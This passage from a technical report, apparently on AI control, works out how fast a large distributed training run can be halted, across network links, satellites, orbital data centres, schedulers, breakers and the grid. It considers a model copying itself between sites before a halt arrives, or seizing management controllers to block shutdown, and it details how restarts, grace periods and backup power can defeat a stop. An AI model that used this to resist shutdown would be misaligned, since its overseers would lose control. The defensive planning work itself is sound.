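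The faulty record crossed the world in seconds, but the switch to disable the damaged code took about 15 minutes to roll out over the same distance. Companies normally release changes in stages so that a mistake shows up in a few places before it can do harm everywhere, and a stop command sent through the normal release process would be delayed in the same way. To halt a run within seconds, the operator needs a switch that is already installed on every machine and that skips the stages. Cloudflare's outage shows the risk of skipping them, but a mistaken halt of a training run leaves chips idle and requires a restart from a checkpoint, which is easier to accept than an outage for millions of customers. A slow recovery, like the hours in Iowa, keeps the chips idle longer but does not delay the halt.

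### Priority, repeated sending and separate routes

The cheapest remedy for queues is to give the stop command priority. The sender marks it as urgent, and each switch sends it ahead of all waiting training traffic. The command then waits at most for the packet already being sent, which takes about 7 microseconds for a large packet on a 10-gigabit link. Priority works only on equipment that acts on the mark, and other companies' networks usually ignore it. It also doesn't help a command stuck inside the sending program, so the command needs its own connection. The network has to stop the training job from marking its own traffic as urgent, or the queue will form again at the higher priority.

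The sender can deal with lost packets by repeating the command without waiting for a timer, for example every 10 milliseconds until the site acknowledges it. A single loss then delays the command by 10 milliseconds instead of 200 or more. The command must have the same effect however many times it arrives, such as "stop this run" rather than "switch to the other state", which a second copy would reverse. Repeated commands can't cross a broken link, but the first copy sent after the routers find another path will arrive.

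A separate control channel avoids both the training traffic and the faults of the network that carries it. It can use a slow, cheap link because a stop command is short. But it must be truly separate, so that it still works when the main network fails. On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. Facebook's backup network for reaching its equipment was down as well, so the company had to send engineers to the buildings. The outage lasted about six hours.

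Separate contracts don't guarantee separate conduits either. In the conduit map that Bozkurt and colleagues studied, two network companies, EarthLink and Level 3, were each in about 85% of all conduits, so at least roughly 70% must have carried both. A developer who bought one route from each company could lose both routes if an excavator cut a conduit they shared.

The usual calculation of reliability assumes that routes fail independently. If each route fails with probability p, the probability that two fail together is p multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. That second probability is also p only if the failures are independent, which gives p² for two routes and pⁿ for n. With p = 1%, two independent routes fail together 0.01% of the time and three 0.0001%.

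Now suppose that a tenth of each route's failures come from a cause that disables all of them, such as a shared conduit, a power cut or a wrong setting. If c is the probability of the shared cause and q the probability that a route fails for reasons of its own, then:

**probability that all n routes fail = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ**

Here c is 0.1% and q about 0.9%, so that each route still fails 1% of the time.

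| Routes to a site | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

With the shared cause, a second route makes a site much less likely to be out of reach, but a third helps very little because no number of routes can bring the probability below 0.1%. For the example run with two routes to each site, the chance that at least one of the 23 sites is out of reach is 0.2% if the routes are independent and about 2.5% if they share a cause at each site, assuming the sites fail independently.

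Money is therefore better spent on finding out what the first two routes have in common than on adding a third. The operator can ask for maps of the actual conduits, give each route its own power supply and routers, and manage the routes with different software. A satellite link avoids the risk of an excavator cutting the cable. Even so, a command might still not get through, so a site needs a way to stop without receiving one.

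## Halting over satellite links and halting computers in orbit

For most halts, sending the stop command by satellite adds only a small delay, even over the highest satellites in common use. Several companies plan to put data centres in orbit, where operators could reach the machines only by sending signals through space. An operator with too few ground stations and no relay satellites might have to wait more than an hour before sending the command.

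### The trip up and down

A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator and stays over one spot, so a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. Radio waves travel at almost exactly the speed of light in a vacuum, so the trip up and down takes at least 239 milliseconds (2 × 35,786 km / 299,792 km/s). Sites away from the equator are farther from the satellite. At 40° north, roughly the latitude of Philadelphia, the minimum is about 250 milliseconds, so a command and its confirmation need at least half a second. Real services are slower. Techlicious reports round trips above 670 milliseconds in early 2026 for HughesNet and Viasat, two geostationary internet providers.

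Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, uses much lower orbits, at around 550 km. A signal takes 3.7 milliseconds to go up and back down if the satellite is directly overhead, and 7.5 milliseconds if it is 25° above the horizon, where it is 1,123 km away.

Published delays for Starlink are several times longer and vary between sources. Starlink reports a median round trip of 25.7 milliseconds for US customers at peak hours in June 2025, with fewer than 1% of measurements above 55. According to POTs and PANs' *Starlink Update* (2026), the company's figure fell from 44 milliseconds in 2022 to about 24 in late 2025. Techlicious puts the US median at around 50. Starlink's figure may be lower because the company measures from its own routers, which leaves out the customer's Wi-Fi. Measurements in Japan for *StarRTT* (2026) averaged about 35 milliseconds when the satellite could see a ground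 station. Distance explains only 7 to 15 milliseconds of each round trip. The rest comes from processing, queues, waiting for a turn to transmit, and the cables beyond the ground station.

A halt command travels only one way, so the satellite link would delay it by about half of Starlink's own latency figure, or about 13 milliseconds. If an operator in San Francisco sent a command that took 36 milliseconds to cross the country by cable and then went by satellite for the last stretch, it would reach a New Jersey site after about 49 milliseconds.

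### Outages

A satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view, so the antenna on the ground has to keep switching to another. Starlink reassigns each antenna every 15 seconds, and some of these handovers fail. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,755 outages over three months in 2023, recorded with two antennas on the Pacific coast of North America. About 87% lasted less than 2 seconds, 3% lasted more than 5 seconds, and the longest lasted 31 seconds. The paper estimates the chance of at least one outage in any given hour at about 80%, which is equivalent to roughly 1.6 outages an hour. If the average outage lasted 2 seconds, an antenna would be out of contact about 0.1% of the time. If an operator sent a halt over Starlink to all 23 sites of the example run, at least one site would be out of contact about 2% of the time. Repeating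 the command would usually get it through within seconds.

These measurements are three years old and the network has grown a great deal since, but the pattern seems to persist. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) also found that most outages at sea were brief, although some lasted until the next scheduled handover. Each ship had several antennas, and an outage of one did not always interrupt a passenger's connection. A second antenna is probably a cheap way to make a data centre's connection more reliable too.

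Failures of the whole network are rarer and much longer. ActuNiger's *Panne historique chez Starlink* reported that a software fault cut off Starlink customers around the world for about two and a half hours in July 2025. Another global outage that August interrupted a US Navy test off California, where two dozen unmanned boats drifted for almost an hour because their operators could not reach them, according to Report's *Reuters: Pentagon finds critical dependency on SpaceX satellite network* (2026). A data centre that lost its only control link this way would keep computing by default.

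### When laser links beat fibre

Newer Starlink satellites can pass data to each other by laser. Light in a vacuum travels 47% faster than in glass, so over a long enough distance a path through space should be quicker than a cable, despite the climb and the descent. Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu (2022), in *When to Crossover from Earth to Space for Lower Latency Data Communications?*, worked out how long. Let d be the distance along the ground, R the Earth's radius (6,378 km), h the satellites' altitude, n the refractive index of the fibre and c the speed of light in a vacuum. With a satellite directly above each site and the angle in radians:

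**fibre time = n × d / c**

**satellite time = [2h + 2(R + h) × sin(d / 2R)] / c**

The term 2h is the distance up to one satellite and down from the other, and the sine term is the length of a straight laser beam between them. The crossover is the ground distance at which a signal takes equally long by satellite and by fiber. For satellites at an altitude of 550 km, it is 2,611 km if the fiber's refractive index is 1.5 and 2,820 km if the index is 1.4675.

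A rougher calculation shows where these numbers come from. Fibre takes 4.90 microseconds per kilometre. A circle 550 km above the ground is 8.6% longer than the circle beneath it, so the laser path takes 3.62 microseconds for each kilometre on the ground. That saves 1.28 microseconds per kilometre, but the climb and descent add 3.67 milliseconds. The saving offsets this delay after 3,670 / 1.28, or about 2,870 km. The real crossover distance is slightly shorter because a straight beam is shorter than the arc assumed here.

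Satellites are seldom directly overhead. If both satellites are 25° above the horizon and the beam between them is no shorter than before, the distance beyond which the satellite link is faster than fibre rises to about 5,400 km. For satellites that both lie between the two sites, the paper gives this distance as 537 km, but that can't be right. Any path through a satellite at an altitude of 550 km is at least 1,100 km long, and in the time a signal takes to travel that path, light in fibre covers about 750 km. A straight fibre would therefore be faster at 537 km. The best case is a single satellite halfway between the sites, which is faster than a straight fibre once the sites are more than about 1,060 km apart.

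A long path needs intermediate satellites, which add little delay if they all lie on the direct line. In *On Crossover Distance for Optical Wireless Satellite Networks and Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu, 2022), two such satellites raise the crossover distance, beyond which the satellite route is faster than fibre, from 2,820 to 2,878 km. Usually, though, the satellites don't lie on the direct line. According to *Starfield* (2026), a Starlink satellite has three to five laser links, which connect it to neighbours in its own orbit and in adjacent ones, and a message has to follow this grid. In *An experimental evaluation of satellite constellation emulators* (2026), one simulated message made nine hops between ground stations in Europe and California, about 9,200 km apart. The round trip took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 60 in a straight line through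 a vacuum. After allowing for the climb and descent, the path between the satellites was about 40% longer than the direct one.

Cables also take detours, which typically add 32% to the straight-line distance in the United States. The table combines both kinds of detour, for satellites at an altitude of 550 km and fiber with a refractive index of 1.47.

| Path between satellites | Cable | Satellites are faster beyond |
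|---|---|---|
| Direct | Straight | 2,800 km |
| Direct, but satellites 25° above the horizon | Straight | 5,400 km |
| 20% longer | Straight | 6,600 km |
| 40% longer | Straight | No distance |
| Direct | 32% longer | 1,300 km |
| 40% longer | 32% longer | 2,600 km |

Typical detours in space and on the ground roughly cancel out, so the crossover stays close to where it started. Processing delays matter more, because with straight paths each extra millisecond in the satellite network moves the crossover out by nearly 800 km. Starlink's measured delays suggest at least 5 extra milliseconds each way. *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance* (Asad Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues, 2025) also reports round-trip times over the Pacific that differed from the theoretical values. The researchers suspect that routing between satellites, queues on board and congestion on the links to the ground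 caused the difference.

Laser links would therefore not speed up a halt of the example run. Its two most distant sites are 1,250 km apart, and a command between them would take at least 8.2 milliseconds through two satellites overhead, or about 13 milliseconds with the extra processing. The fibre ring delivers it within 12 milliseconds. Lasers could save time in a run with sites on several continents, at least until hollow-core fibre connected them. A straight hollow-core cable would be faster than satellites at any distance, because its signal travels 2% slower than light in a vacuum, while the path between the satellites is about 8.6% longer than the route along the ground, even without the climb and descent.

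### A slow link as a backup

An operator can send the command by cable and satellite at the same time, and the site acts on whichever copy arrives first, so adding a slow satellite link never delays a halt. If the cable fails, the geostationary link adds about a quarter of a second, or 5% of one training step in the example run. Waiting for routers with default settings to detect a silent failure could instead take three minutes.

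A single geostationary satellite can cover the whole eastern United States, so one transmission can reach all 23 sites within a few milliseconds of each other. The dishes also never have to switch satellites.

In the example run, a model takes about a fifth of a second to copy itself to a neighbouring site. A halt command sent through a geostationary satellite takes a quarter of a second, so it would arrive too late to stop the copying. A command sent over Starlink would stop it only partway through.

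A satellite backup can also fail along with the cable it replaces, because most Starlink traffic comes straight back down to a nearby ground station and continues by fibre. In the Japanese measurements, newer satellites with lasers appeared to use them for only a fifth of connections, and older ones for about one in 22. If the ground station's fibre shares a conduit with the site's own cable, one excavator can cut both. The operator should ask where the traffic comes down and what route it takes from there.

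Starlink claims that its service kept working throughout the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A site could use the link during such a blackout only if its antenna had a power supply independent of the grid. Using two satellite companies, one with satellites in low orbit and one with geostationary satellites, would also protect against a software fault like Starlink's in July 2025.

### What is in orbit so far

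When the computers are in orbit, the satellite link is no longer a backup. Very little AI hardware has flown. The startup Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100 GPU in November 2025 and trained a small model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. Google followed in 2026 with a refrigerator-sized satellite called MVP, the first test in orbit for Project Suncatcher, its research on orbital data centres. MVP carries four of Google's own AI chips, with about as much computing power as one server. It is meant to answer simple queries with Google's Gemini model, and its chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool. Neither mission tested training across several satellites.

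On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a far larger system, SpaceX's Starmind, a network of up to one million computing satellites. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one into service and two more years to reach 100,000 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan*). The company still needs approval of its plan for avoiding debris before it can use orbits above 600 km, and the US Government Accountability Office has named heat as another major obstacle.

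SpaceX may start sooner than the licence requires. NVIDIA has designed a computer with 72 GPUs, Kyber Galaxy, for SpaceX's satellites and plans a first launch in 2027. Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026) lists its uses as running trained models and processing images of the Earth, not training. If each satellite carried one Kyber Galaxy, matching the example run's 51,000 racks of 72 GPUs would take 51,000 satellites, more than four times as many as Starlink has today. Halting a large training run in orbit is a problem for the 2030s at the earliest, unless launches go much faster than the licence requires, but designers have to work out how to do it before the satellites launch.

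### Waiting for a satellite to pass

A satellite at 550 km circles the Earth in about 96 minutes. Fang and colleagues note that a low satellite is visible from any one place for only 2 to 10 minutes at a time. If a ground station can reach the satellite only when it is at least 10° above the horizon, contact lasts about 8 minutes on a good pass. Without relay satellites, a command that misses this window has to wait for the next one.

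The wait depends on where the ground station is. Orbits with near-constant sunlight, which suit solar-powered computers, pass close to both poles. A satellite in such an orbit comes within range of a station near one pole on every circuit, so the longest wait is 88 minutes (a 96-minute circuit minus an 8-minute pass), and the average for a command issued at a random moment is about 40 minutes. Waits can be much longer from a station in Virginia, because the Earth turns about 24° during each circuit and most circuits pass too far to the east or west. The station typically gets one or two usable passes in the morning and one or two in the evening, with 10 hours or more between the two groups.

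More stations shorten the wait. A station near each pole brings the longest gap down to 40 minutes. To eliminate the gap, the operator would need to cover the whole surface of the Earth. Each station covers a circle about 1,700 km in radius, so full coverage would take around 60 stations even if the circles fitted together without overlapping, and many would have to be in the ocean.

If a run is spread over many satellites that don't fly together, one of them has nearly always just left the ground station's view when the emergency begins. The run hasn't halted until that satellite stops, so the wait is close to the longest possible for a single satellite.

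### Reaching the computers through relays

Relay satellites remove most of this delay. In its *Consolidated Opposition* (2026), a reply to critics of its application to the FCC, SpaceX wrote that its orbital data centres will rely almost entirely on laser links between satellites, with radio as a limited backup. With these links, an operator can send a command to any satellite in view, and the satellites relay it to the target. A target on the far side of the Earth is about 21,800 km away along the orbit, so the command takes 73 milliseconds to reach it by the direct path and about 100 if the route is 40% longer.

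| Way to reach the satellite | Longest wait plus travel time |
|---|---|
| One station in Virginia | 10 hours or more |
| One station near a pole | 88 minutes |
| One station near each pole | 40 minutes |
| Relay satellites | About 0.1 seconds |

*Near-realtime Earth Observation Via Starlink LEO Satellite Constellation* (2025) examines the same idea for satellites that photograph the Earth. It estimates from measurements on the ground that an extra 2,100 km of laser path loses 0.35% more packets. That is 70 times the loss rate on Verizon's North American network, but it would make little difference to an operator who repeats the halt command every few milliseconds.

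The larger risk is that every satellite in the run depends on the same relays. If an orbital data centre had relied on Starlink during the July 2025 outage, its operator might have had no contact with it for two and a half hours. With a backup radio on each satellite and a ground station near each pole, the operator could have reached every satellite within 40 minutes, so the stations are worth keeping even if laser links normally carry all the traffic.

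### Timers and power switches on board

A timer on the satellite can stop the computers without any contact. It can stop them at a fixed time, or when the operator fails to renew a permission before it expires. The second kind of timer must run for longer than the longest ordinary gap in contact, or it will stop healthy runs. With a single polar station and an allowance for one missed pass, it must run for at least 184 minutes (two orbits of 96 minutes, less an 8-minute pass). With relays, a one-minute timer would have outlasted every outage that Fang and colleagues recorded. It would still have stopped the run during the global outage of July 2025, which would have been correct because the operator had lost control.

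Such a timer is harder to build for orbit than for the ground because charged particles can flip bits in a chip's memory. When Google exposed its chips to a particle beam, restarting them usually cleared the errors. But if a restart also reset the timer, each one would extend the time the chips are allowed to compute. The timer therefore needs its own radiation-resistant circuit, and after a restart the AI chips should stay off until that circuit signals that time remains.

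Nobody can cut the power to a computer in orbit by hand. When Facebook's engineers lost remote access to their data centres in 2021, they could still drive to the buildings. A satellite's solar panels supply power whenever they face the sun, and waiting for the satellite to fall would take too long in an emergency, since MVP could stay in orbit for up to six years.

The designer has to put a switch between the panels and the AI computers, and power the radio and the switch's controller separately so that the satellite can still receive commands and report back. If the switch sticks closed, the operator could turn the panels away from the sun and let the batteries run down, or stop the cooling pumps so that the chips overheat and shut themselves off. Both methods are slow and depend on other equipment still responding to commands. A second power switch in series with the first, on its own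 control circuit, is a better safeguard because opening either one cuts the power.

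## Stopping the computation and the power at each site

Once a stop command reaches a site, the time it takes to halt the computation depends on the method the site uses. Killing the training processes takes seconds, and opening the right electrical breaker takes about a tenth of a second. If the site only cuts off its grid supply, the chips may keep computing for hours on batteries and generators.

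### Asking the job to save and exit

Large clusters run a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines and starts and ends them. Kubernetes and Slurm, two of the most widely used, normally end a job in two stages. The scheduler first sends every process a termination request (SIGTERM), which a program can ignore or use as a chance to save its work and exit. If a process is still running when a grace period expires, the scheduler, as Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* describes, has the operating system end it by force (SIGKILL), which the program can't block.

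The default grace period in Kubernetes is 30 seconds (Raveendran, 2024), and Slurm has the same default. Whoever sets up a job can choose a longer one, and a job with a one-hour grace period could keep training for an hour after the request to stop. The operator therefore needs to override the job's setting when sending the request. According to Katz (2024), the fastest graceful stop in Kubernetes uses a grace period of one second.

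In the example run, 30 seconds is barely enough to save a checkpoint. A checkpoint typically needs about 14 bytes per parameter, with two for the weight and 12 for a more precise copy of it and the optimiser's running averages. For 72 trillion parameters, that is about 1,000 terabytes. The average site has about 40,000 servers, so if each one wrote its share to its own drive at 1 gigabyte per second, saving would take 25 seconds. Finishing the current training step could add up to 4.8 seconds. With a shared storage system that accepts 1 terabyte per second, saving would take about 17 minutes, and the scheduler would kill the job long before the save finished.

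In synchronous training, all the sites have the same copy of the model, so only one of them has to save it. The operator can kill the processes at the other 22 sites at once and lose no work, provided that the remaining site has the complete optimiser data and saves successfully. The run halts only when that site stops too.

Some programs don't react to the termination request at all. Most training programs use Python, which handles the request only between its own instructions. If the program is waiting inside other software, such as for gradients from a machine that has already stopped, it may not start saving before the grace period ends.

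### Killing the processes

An operator who doesn't need a new checkpoint can skip the grace period. The processes then usually end within a few seconds, and the chips stop computing once they finish the short tasks already in their queues. The servers and the network stay on, and the latest checkpoint is still on disk.

A forced kill may not immediately end a process that is waiting inside the operating system for a drive or chip to respond. Slurm waits 60 seconds by default before it classes such a process as unkillable and stops giving the machine new jobs. This doesn't end the process, so the operator has to restart the machine or switch it off.

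Kubernetes can also delete a job's record immediately, without waiting for the machine to confirm that the job's processes have ended. If the machine has lost contact with the scheduler, the processes may keep running after the record has been deleted.

The command should go to every machine, because machines that depend on a stopped one can take a long time to give up. PyTorch, the software that most developers use for training, by default waits 10 minutes for an exchange between NVIDIA chips before treating it as failed. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that carries out these exchanges, has no overall time limit of its own. On InfiniBand, a common type of network in AI clusters, NCCL by default waits about 4.3 seconds for a reply and retries seven times, so it takes roughly half a minute to give up on a dead connection. This limit doesn't apply if the connection works but the program at the other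 end has frozen.

### What a forced stop loses

During training, the current weights and the optimiser's data are in the machines' working memory. A forced stop erases them, so the developer has to resume from the last checkpoint and repeat the training done since then. If the run saves a checkpoint every T minutes and the emergency comes at a random moment, the stop loses T/2 minutes of training on average and T minutes at most.

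If the example run saves every 30 minutes, a forced stop would lose an average of 15 minutes of work, or about 190 training steps. With 3.7 million GPUs, that is around 925,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.9 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. This is a lot to pay for a false alarm, but very little compared with the cost of a 100-day run.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the training progress lost in a stop. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps copies of the training state in the host computers' memory, so a stop that leaves the hosts running loses almost no progress. The developer loses this advantage if the emergency calls for erasing every copy in working memory.

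### Keeping the run from restarting

Machines fail often in a large run, so developers set up their software to restart failed jobs automatically. This can undo a halt. If an operator kills the processes but leaves the job's instructions in place, Kubernetes can start replacements within seconds. Slurm by default puts a batch job back in the queue when one of its machines fails, so if an operator switches off servers, Slurm can restart the job on others. PyTorch's launcher doesn't restart failed processes by default, but developers of long runs often configure it to.

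The halt command should first mark the run as one that must not restart, and then end its processes. In Kubernetes, suspending the job does both. The mark has to be on every scheduler that could start the run, including those at other sites, and it should remain until a person removes it.

A setting on each server determines whether it stays off, switches on, or returns to its previous state when power returns. Unless servers are set to stay off, those that were running when a site lost power will start again as soon as someone closes the breaker.

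### Switching servers off remotely

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main processors have frozen or are off. An operator can use it to cut the server's power without relying on the operating system. Redfish, a common standard for these controllers, defines both a graceful shutdown and a forced one. In an emergency, the operator needs the forced one, because a graceful shutdown depends on the server's software.

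The standard doesn't guarantee how fast the power goes off. A few seconds per server is a reasonable estimate, similar to the four seconds it normally takes to force a computer off by holding down its power button. Contacting all the servers can take much longer. If a program switched off 500 servers at a time and each group took 4 seconds, the 40,000 servers of an average site would take more than 5 minutes. A distribution tree like the one for sending the command to racks would avoid most of this delay. So would a switch that cut the power to a whole rack, because the average site has only about 2,200 racks.

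Resetting a server ends the computation as quickly as switching it off, but the server then restarts and may rejoin the run a few minutes later.

Management controllers are also a target. An intruder, or the model itself, with administrator access to the management network may be able to block the shutdown command or switch machines back on. A breaker with its own control wiring doesn't have this weakness.

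### Which breaker to open

Breakers are the fastest way to cut power. The best public figures for their speed come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, on a power failure in July 2024. A 230-kilovolt line developed a fault, and equipment on the line detected and cleared it six times, taking 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. Breakers inside a data centre are smaller but should open about as quickly once they receive a command. The servers' power supplies store enough energy to keep them running for another few hundredths of a second.

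The breaker has to be between the batteries and the servers. A data centre normally has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over so quickly when the grid voltage drops that the servers never notice. NERC describes three designs, and each needs a different kind of switch:

- In a centralised design, battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts each supply a section of the building. An average site in the example run draws about 435 megawatts, so the operator would have to open the output breakers of roughly 90 to 220 units.
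- In a decentralised design, small batteries of 3 to 4 kilowatts are inside the racks. Opening a breaker anywhere outside the rack leaves them running, so they need a command of their own to switch off.
- In a rotary design, a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. The operator has to disconnect the output or stop both the flywheel's generator and the engine.

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button for firefighters, which disconnects the equipment and its UPS together. A developer could connect the halt command to the same circuit. The cooling pumps should be on a separate circuit so they can remove the remaining heat.

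### Why cutting the grid supply may not stop the chips

Opening a breaker at the substation does not immediately stop the chips at a site with backup power. Batteries take over at once and usually last for minutes, which is long enough to start the generators. The chips can then run until the fuel runs out, and data centres commonly store enough for a day or more.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), ranks cutting the grid supply last of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control. They consider it the least precise and most costly response, and "at best a weak backstop". Colgan and colleagues consider going to court more realistic if companies do not stop the system themselves. Among the obstacles to a power cut, they list on-site backup power, which they say kept data centres running in two recent events. The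 official reports describe three such events, all in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion Energy.

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. NERC found that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power and that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. A power line had tried to reconnect itself several times, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. Many of the data centres used a control that counts such dips and typically switches to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts left the grid at once. These data centres stayed on backup power for hours because someone had to reconnect them by hand.

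PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, reports a second loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, another 230-kilovolt line failed, and data centres with a demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres with a further 1,099 megawatts of demand to switch over. PJM's total load fell by 3,779 megawatts, nearly 4%.

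*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, describes what happens inside a facility during such an event. A switch operates, the batteries take over, and the facility keeps computing "without dropping a transaction". The backup equipment would respond the same way to a deliberate power cut, although none of these events was an attempt to stop an AI system.

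Some data centres don't rely on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the example run needs. A smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours. To stop such a site, an operator would have to shut down both the main and backup generators, or cut the power to the servers directly.

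Cutting the grid supply would also work at some sites. Microsoft says its Atlanta site has no on-site generators or UPS systems for the GPUs because the local grid is reliable enough. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after a power cut, so it needs backup power less than a hospital's booking system does. Judging a halt plan therefore requires knowing what backup equipment each site has and which machines it supplies.

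### What a sudden halt does to the grid

Power plants have to generate as much electricity as customers use at every moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the surplus energy speeds up the generators, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Both effects occur whether a data center's chips have stopped or have only switched to batteries. Killing the training processes affects the grid nearly as much as opening a breaker, since idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

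The grid withstood all three events in Virginia. In July 2024, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The highest voltage was 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting equipment that normally supports the voltage. In July 2026, PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standards allow 30.

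The example run's 10 gigawatts are 6.7 times the demand lost in July 2024 and 2.6 times that lost in July 2026. If frequency rose in proportion to the lost demand, the 2024 figures would imply a rise of about 0.31 hertz. The frequency would then stay below 60.5 hertz, and NERC's standards prohibit protective equipment from disconnecting eastern power plants for high frequency up to that level. This estimate extrapolates from a single event, and the grid's response depends on which plants are running, but it suggests that the rise in frequency alone would probably not cause a blackout.

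Voltage is harder to judge because it depends on local conditions. It helps that the run's sites are spread from Illinois to Georgia, whereas the data centres in the 2026 event were close together. But each site would remove 300 to 800 megawatts of demand from its part of the grid within a fraction of a second. High voltage can also cause other data centres to disconnect from the grid, including ones unrelated to the run, as the second wave in Virginia showed.

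### Current rules on large loads

Regulators have begun to treat sudden losses of data-centre demand as a recurring problem. According to POWER Magazine, NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025. NERC (2026) has also published a separate review of similar losses at cryptocurrency mines. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert. The reason, according to Davis (2026) in a presentation for PJM, is that the reductions and power swings happen within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

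The NERC alert lists seven actions for grid companies. Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026) explains that planners should collect technical data on each large computing load, including its protection settings and how fast its demand can rise or fall. A developer with an emergency halt should include it in this data, because a grid model that omits it will underestimate how much demand can disappear at once.

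The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft covers computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Every site in the example run exceeds 50 megawatts. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

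Much of this work concerns "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Texas has required it since 1 August 2026. PJM expects NERC's national ride-through requirements in 2027, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM has proposed its own in the meantime. These rules address accidental disconnections, so they are unlikely to prevent a deliberate halt. A limit on how quickly a site may reduce its demand could prevent one, so a developer should make sure its utility agreement has an exception for emergencies.

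### Stopping the sites in stages

The operator can reduce the shock to the grid by stopping the sites in groups. With G groups and a fixed interval between them:

**added halt time = (G − 1) × interval**

The events in Virginia give two rough ways to choose the interval between shutdowns. In 2024, the grid absorbed a loss of 1,500 megawatts, and the frequency settled after four minutes. Three average sites together draw about 1,300 megawatts, so shutting down the 23 sites in eight groups, four minutes apart, would add 28 minutes. In 2026, PJM rebalanced 3,779 megawatts in nine minutes, or about 420 megawatts per minute. At that pace, 10 gigawatts would take 24 minutes.

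| Plan | Groups | Interval | Added halt time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites at once | 1 | None | 0 s |
| One site at a time, quickly | 23 | 1 s | 22 s |
| One site at a time, slowly | 23 | 10 s | 220 s |
| Three sites at a time | 8 | 4 min | 1,680 s |

The slowest plan would let the last sites run about 350 more training steps if they could train without the others. Intervals of 10 seconds should give the automatic controls at power plants time to react to each shutdown, although grid operators would still have to handle most of the surplus power afterwards. Sites in the same group should be far apart, because the effect on voltage is mainly local. No interval is short enough if the model is already copying itself to a neighbouring site.

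A better approach is to stop the training immediately and reduce the electrical demand gradually. The chips can do meaningless calculations, fewer each minute, until the grid has adjusted. NVIDIA's GB300 systems have a feature of this kind, which keeps drawing power when a job ends abruptly and then reduces the draw smoothly. The example run would probably need something similar anyway, because its chips all wait for gradients at the same time in every step. Without smoothing, demand at all 23 sites would dip together every 5 seconds.

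Replacing training with meaningless calculations doesn't delay the halt, but it depends on software or firmware that the operator still trusts. Electricity meter readings can't show whether the machines are running those calculations or still training. If the model may have taken control of the machines, it is safer to cut the power at once and accept the disturbance to the grid.

A third option is to reduce supply along with demand. Each site in the example run is near a gas-fired plant with enough spare capacity to supply it. If the halt command also disconnected a matching amount of generation, the surplus would be much smaller. Grid operators already use automatic schemes that disconnect generators when an important line fails. Using one to halt a training run would require the plant owner's agreement and careful testing, and the plant might take hours to return to service.

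The table below compares the methods at a single site, with times measured from when the command reaches the equipment. The times for killing processes and switching off servers are estimates. "Since last checkpoint" assumes that no other site saves the current state.

| Method | Local stop time | Kind of halt | Work lost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save and exit | About 30 s by default, or many minutes with slow storage and a longer grace period | Chips stop computing, power and network stay on | None if saving succeeds | Leaves a new copy of the model on disk |
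| Kill the processes | A few seconds, or over a minute if a process is stuck | Chips stop computing, power and network stay on | Since last checkpoint | Sudden drop in demand, possible automatic restart |
| Kill the processes, then lower demand gradually | A few seconds for training, about 25 minutes for power | Training stops, chips do meaningless work for a time | Since last checkpoint | Little effect on the grid, some wasted electricity |
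| Switch off servers remotely | A few seconds, or over 5 minutes in small groups | Servers lose power and working memory | Since last checkpoint | Sudden drop in demand, some machines may fail to restart |
| Open breakers between batteries and servers | About 0.1 s | Servers lose power and working memory | Since last checkpoint | Sudden drop in demand, possible loss of cooling |
| Cut the grid supply, no backup power | About 0.1 s | Servers lose power and working memory | Since last checkpoint | Sudden drop in demand, other customers may lose power |
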